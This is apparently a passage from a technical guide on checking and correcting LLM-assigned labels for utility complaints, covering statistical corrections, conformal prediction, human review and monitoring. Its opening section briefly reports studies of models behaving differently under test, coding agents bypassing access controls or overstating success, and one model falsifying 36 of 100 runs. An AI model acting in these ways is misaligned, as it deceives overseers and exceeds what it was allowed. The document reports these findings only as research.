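### The case for worrying about ordinary error first

On routine tasks, there is good reason to worry more about ordinary mistakes than about models behaving differently under test. The models in Grote and colleagues' experiment mishandled 58% of the requests whose category was missing, which can be explained without assuming that they recognised a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed signs of recognising a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. Serious misconduct was rare even in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, which give a model far more freedom than sorting complaints does. A monitoring program flagged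 0.063% of Astra's runs for severe problems and 13.62% for minor ones, such as overstating success.

These rates measure how often problems occur, not how much harm they do. Severe cases in the coding tasks included bypassing access controls, which matters far more than exaggerating progress in a report. A model that fails only under a rare condition could also cause many errors at once when that condition arises.

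GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 falsified runs out of 100 are the strongest reason to take deliberate falsification seriously. But they came from a task about the welfare of AI models, and complaints about gas bills give a model no comparable reason to falsify labels. The supplier would therefore do better to use its first day of extra testing on blank forms and missing categories. An organisation that used a model to label data about AI systems would have more reason to also test for deliberate falsification.

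## Safeguards in use: corrected totals, referral to people and live sampling

The supplier's model will mislabel some complaints in use, however well the supplier tests for blank forms and missing categories. A wrong label delays one customer. The errors also may not cancel out when the supplier counts labels, for example to decide how many safety engineers to hire. In the test on 1,000 complaints, the model was 93% accurate, but it put 100 complaints under Safety when the true number was 50.

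### Small errors in large totals

Errors can also create a false difference between two groups. Suppose customers have either an old meter or a new one, and 5% of the complaints from each group concern safety. The model finds 90% of these in both groups, but it wrongly flags 5% of the other complaints about the old meter and 10% of those about the new one, because it misreads the new meter's error codes. It will flag about 9% of the old-meter complaints and 14% of the new-meter ones, so the new meter will look more dangerous. Running the model on more complaints won't correct this difference and will make it look more certain.

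The pattern of the errors can therefore matter more than their number. To show this, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the log odds of a bad reaction by 1.0, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They then estimated the drug's effect from three sets of imperfect labels.

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
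|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Reactions missed mostly among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Reactions missed mostly among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labels gave the smallest error in the result. Random labelling mistakes usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, as Fang and colleagues also show with simulated data, but mistakes that depend on the group can bias the result in either direction.

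Yang and Wang then had eight models score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American schools. With the original human scores, the programme's effect was 0.44. With the models' scores, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not come closest to the human estimate of the effect. In a second reanalysis, of Russian state television news, results from some models supported the original finding that officials get credit for good economic news, while results from others suggested that officials get the blame for bad news.

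### How often model labels change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on a much larger scale. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science research. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels.

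They counted three kinds of wrong conclusion: finding a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missing one that the human labels showed, and finding one in the opposite direction. The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference:

risk = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

For GPT-4o, the best model tested, this is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 31%. For models with about a billion parameters it was 50%, close to the 53% that random labels produced. On one task, even a model with an F1 score of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

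Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in these errors. This figure calls for caution because the whole analysis explained only 15% of the variance and considered only the prompt's level of detail and whether it had examples. The analysis also treated the F1 score as a separate factor, so any benefit from a prompt that raised accuracy was attributed to accuracy. Choosing a model and prompt after seeing the results could still change almost any conclusion. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), who tested six open models on four political science tasks, likewise found that interactions between such choices mattered more than any single choice.

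A hundred human labels used alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for a full set of uncorrected model labels. But a sample of 100 rarely shows a significant difference, real or not. Random labels had a false positive rate of only 8%, but they missed 93% of the real differences. The result for 1,000 human labels is more persuasive, because the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used model labels.

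In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that conclusions vary widely with the model and prompt but questions the error rates. The study treats the human labels as correct, although a good model may sometimes be more reliable than the original annotators. About half of the hypotheses compare texts with and without a certain keyword, which may itself influence the model's label. Card also argues that almost any two groups of texts differ a little, so a "false positive" may be a real difference that the human labels were too few to detect. Splitting the texts at random would give a cleaner measure, since any difference would then be due to chance, but the researchers did not report their random splits separately.

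The study's models are also old. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* included newer ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the seven tasks where the three doctoral students agreed most, their average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. If people would have disagreed just as much, some of the 31% may not be due to the models.

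Two equally good sets of labels can contain different errors, so better agreement does not remove the problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*) found in three datasets that the choice of measure could reverse the sign of a regression result. Correcting the estimates with human labels made them valid again but less precise.

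### Correcting a total from known error rates

The simplest correction needs only the model's sensitivity and specificity. Let r be the true share of Safety complaints and f the share that the model flags. The flags consist of the true cases that the model finds and the other complaints that it flags by mistake:

f = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms that contain r gives:

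f = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r + (1 − specificity)

Solving for r produces the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and 10% of complaints flagged, r = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. Of 10,000 complaints, about 588 are true cases. The model finds about 529 of them and wrongly flags about 471 others, for a total of 1,000 flags.

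This correction still works when the base rate changes, provided the error rates stay the same. If the model flags 22% of complaints in winter, the estimate is 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%. But if specificity has fallen to 0.90 and the model flags 10%, the numerator is 0.10 + 0.90 − 1, so the estimate is zero and mistakes alone would account for every flag. A supplier that still used the old figure of 0.95 would report 588 dangerous complaints when there might be none.

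The error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval that accounts for their uncertainty. If the supplier measured specificity on 200 complaints about other things and sensitivity on 50 Safety complaints, the paper's basic variance formula gives a 95% interval around 5.9% of about 2.4% to 9.3%, even with 10,000 complaints to count. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity, because most complaints are not about safety. With 1,000 labelled complaints about other things instead of 200, the margin would fall from 3.5 percentage points to 1.7. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of whichever kind of complaint will narrow the interval most.

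### Correcting a total from a random sample

Prediction-powered inference measures the model's average error directly. People label a random sample of the same complaints, and the supplier subtracts the model's average excess in that sample from its overall rate:

corrected rate = model's rate on the unlabelled texts − (model's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

Suppose staff label 500 of 10,000 complaints, and the model flags 10% of the remaining 9,500 as Safety complaints. In the sample of 500, the model flags 52, of which 28 are correct, and misses another 3. The model's rate in the sample is therefore 10.4%, while the staff's is 6.2% (31 complaints). Subtracting the difference of 4.2 points from 10% gives a corrected rate of 5.8%.

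The correction can be made more precise by changing how much weight it gives to the model. A refined version starts from the people's rate and adjusts it only if the sample happens to contain unusually many or few flagged complaints:

corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (model's rate on the unlabelled texts − model's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the model. The best value here is about 0.5. The table compares the methods on the supplier's figures.

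| Method | Estimated share of Safety complaints | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model's flags, uncorrected | 10.0% | ±0.6 |
| The 500 human labels alone | 6.2% | ±2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 5.7% | ±2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.8% | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ ≈ 0.5 | 6.0% | ±1.6 |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin of error and is the furthest from the truth. Plain prediction-powered inference is no more precise than the human labels alone, because the model makes almost as many mistakes as there are Safety complaints. The refined version is about as precise as 880 human labels, so the model adds as much precision as about 380 more human labels would.

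### Which correction to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labelled cases are a random sample of the whole. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it can remain valid when the base rate changes. In the supplier's example, the model overcounts by about 4.1 points when 5.9% of complaints concern safety, but by only 2 points when 20% do. Subtracting the old 4.1 points from the winter figure of 22% would give 17.9% instead of 20%. A supplier should use prediction-powered inference if it can label a new random sample every month. If it has to reuse old labels, it can use Rogan-Gladen, but only if it has reason to believe that the error rates are unchanged.

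Reusing error rates is especially risky with judge models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, this figure was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by this figure, so a low value magnifies every error in the estimate. One comparison there used the same error rates for both models and gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. If the supplier uses a judge to compare two models' summaries, people therefore need to check summaries from both.

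Studies disagree about how much these corrections help in estimating a relationship rather than a total. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false positives but could raise the rate of missed differences by up to 60 points. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, measured how close the estimates came to those from a full set of expert labels. On average across four datasets, both correction methods they tested came closer than the same number of expert labels used alone. One of the methods, design-based supervised learning, did best overall but did worse than the expert labels alone on a misinformation dataset. Both studies can be right, because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still miss the threshold for significance. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues used at least 200 expert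 labels because the corrections were unstable with fewer.

None of these margins includes the uncertainty from the choice of judge and prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the correct intervals were about two to three times as wide. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human labels to remove the average error of whichever prompt the supplier uses, while a raw rate still includes that error.

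Both corrections also assume that every text has one right label. *Observational Equivalence* offers bounds for cases where some texts have more than one reasonable label. Suppose 500 of 10,000 complaints clearly concern safety and another 300 could reasonably go either way. Counting none of the 300 gives 5%, and counting all of them gives 8%. The range shows the manager how much the result depends on a rule for borderline complaints that nobody has written, and more labelling would not settle what that rule should be.

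### Referring doubtful cases to people

Correcting a total does not fix the classification of any individual complaint. To prevent a gas leak report from going to the Billing desk, the supplier has to find the doubtful classifications and have people decide where those complaints go.

The probability the model assigns to its label, such as the 0.91 for "Billing" in the first example, is one signal of doubt. Constrained decoding can inflate this figure. In the complaint about the rude call centre, it raised "Billing" from 0.22 to 0.55 by blocking the words the model was most likely to write. If the model reasons before it answers, the label's probability depends on that reasoning and can be close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. If the host returns no probabilities, the supplier can ask the model to state its confidence, or run the prompt several times and count how often the answer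 changes.

A confidence measure is calibrated if answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The supplier can check this by grouping labelled complaints by confidence. Its 1,000 test complaints might divide like this:

| Model's confidence | Complaints | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 61 | 61% |

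If staff decide every complaint on which the model's confidence is 0.95 or less, they will handle 300 complaints, including 63 of the 70 errors. They will not see the other 7. A threshold works if the model's errors tend to have lower confidence than its correct answers, even if the confidence values are not calibrated. Testers should choose the threshold on development cases and score it on test cases, as they should with a prompt.

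One threshold may not suit every category. If all 7 unseen errors were gas leaks filed under Billing, the 99% figure would understate the danger. The supplier could also refer to staff any complaint that the model gives at least a 2% probability of belonging in Safety, even if it ranks another category first. Staff would then see many harmless complaints, but finding a leak may justify the extra work.

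Disagreement between models is another signal. *Observational Equivalence* measures it as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answer "yes". The measure is 0 when all the models agree, 0.26 when two dissent and 0.5 when they divide evenly. On the seven tasks with better human agreement, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three students agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they differed.

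Disagreement between models therefore helps to find ambiguous texts, but not mistakes that all the models share, such as interpreting "Incitement to Violence" too literally. The evidence for using a model's stated confidence is less encouraging. Baumann and colleagues had people label the texts on which the model reported the least confidence, but this made little difference to the conclusions of their regressions compared with choosing texts at random. They did not test whether low confidence picks out individual errors.

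### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the model returns a set of labels instead of one. The method sets the threshold to guarantee that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The supplier starts with n labelled complaints that it did not use to write the prompt. For each, it calculates a score from the probability that the model gave to the correct label:

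score = 1 − P(correct label)

It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k, rounding up if necessary:

k = (n + 1) × 0.95

With 199 complaints, this is the 190th score. If that score is 0.80, the set for a new complaint includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. The double charge has a probability of 0.91 for Billing, so its set contains only Billing and the program can file it automatically. The rudeness complaint has 0.55 for Billing and 0.35 for Other, so its set contains both labels and a person decides.

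The guarantee holds if the new complaint is exchangeable with the 199 old ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the combined order. The score therefore has at least a 190 in 200 chance of falling at or below the threshold, in which case the set includes the right label. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but if they are poor, the sets become larger and people get more work.

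The 95% guarantee is an average over all complaints. Safety makes up only 5% of them, so the sets could omit Safety every time it is right and still meet the guarantee. The supplier can avoid this by calculating a separate threshold for each category, which needs at least 19 labelled Safety complaints for a 95% guarantee and more for a useful one. Automatic answers can also be wrong more than 5% of the time. If half of the complaints get several labels and those sets always contain the right one, up to 10% of the single-label answers could be wrong.

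The guarantee also depends on exchangeability. After the new meter arrives, the old scores no longer show how the model's probabilities relate to the right labels. If a complaint fits none of the permitted categories, no set can contain its right label.

### What people catch after seeing the model's answer

Referral removes only the errors that people correct. If staff correct 50 of the 63 errors that reach them, 13 remain, and the 7 that nobody reviewed bring the total to 20 errors in 1,000 complaints, or 2%. If staff correct only half of the 63, the final error rate is about 4%.

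People are probably less likely to correct a model's answer if they see it first, as the British transport department's evaluations suggested. People who had watched a film clip also often accepted a wrong detail from a summary of it, so memory is not a reliable safeguard either. Neither result shows what share of a model's errors a trained complaints team would catch.

The supplier can measure that share by planting errors. It gives staff complaints whose correct labels it knows, shows a wrong label as if the model had chosen it, and counts the corrections. If staff correct 30 of 50, the 95% interval for the share they catch is about 46% to 72%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, because a gas leak labelled Billing is easier to notice than a prepayment meter complaint in the wrong category. Somebody also has to restore the correct labels before the complaints reach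 a desk.

For important cases, it is safer to hide the model's answer until the person has chosen a label. This takes longer, but it produces an independent label that the supplier can also use to score the model. Similarly, someone checking a summary can note the essential points of the engineer's report before reading the model's version.

### Sampling live outputs

If people review only the low-confidence answers, they miss the errors made with high confidence. Suppose the model starts filing complaints about a new meter under Billing with a confidence of 0.99. None of them falls below the review threshold, so staff see fewer problems while the system gets worse. To notice this, the supplier has to label a random share of all outputs, including the accepted ones.

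It can sample doubtful answers more heavily, as long as it weights the results. Suppose 3,000 of a month's 10,000 complaints fall below the confidence threshold, and staff label 250 from each side of it without seeing the model's answers. They find 52 errors among the doubtful answers (20.8%) and 2 among the confident ones (0.8%). The model's error rate is:

0.3 × 20.8% + 0.7 × 0.8% = 6.8%

Dividing 54 errors by 500 would give 10.8%, which is too high because doubtful cases are overrepresented in the sample. Design-based supervised learning corrects for this kind of uneven sampling in regressions by weighting each human label according to its chance of selection.

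To monitor the whole system, the supplier also needs to sample final labels, after any corrections by staff. Suppose 2% of final labels are normally wrong and the supplier wants to notice a rise to 4%. A simple random sample of 500 labels each month would contain about 10 errors at the normal rate and about 20 after the rise. The table shows two possible rules for raising an alarm with monthly samples of this size.

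| Raise an alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of noticing a rise to 4% in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 errors or more | 5% | 44% | 85% |
| 19 errors or more | 0.7% | 8% | 62% |

With only 100 labels a month, an alarm set at 5 errors would still have a 5% chance of going off falsely but would detect the rise only 37% of the time. These figures assume that the supplier knows the normal rate. If the 2% is an estimate from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 900 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

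Five hundred labels a month is about 25 per working day. The supplier can use the same labels to correct its monthly totals if it has recorded the model's original answers. Rare categories need extra work, because 500 random complaints contain only about 25 about safety. A rise in missed safety complaints from the usual 2 or 3 to 5 could easily be chance. The supplier could add a second sample of complaints that the model filed under other categories but gave some probability of being Safety. It could also record every complaint that a desk sends back, although this finds only the mistakes that staff notice.

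The method also works for summaries, with a judge model in place of the classifier, although omissions need a separate check. Suppose the judge marks 12% of a month's summaries as unfaithful. In a random sample of 200 of them, the judge marks 13% as unfaithful, while people who check the same summaries against the source mark 9%. Subtracting the 4-point difference from 12% gives an estimate of 8% for the month.

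An alarm shows that errors have become more common, but it doesn't identify the cause. A rise from 2% to 4% could mean that customers are writing about something new, that the host has changed the model, or that staff have begun to accept the model's answers without reading the complaints. Comparing the model's original labels with the final ones would distinguish the last cause from the others. If the supplier then rewrites the prompt, the next month's sample can show whether the change worked.
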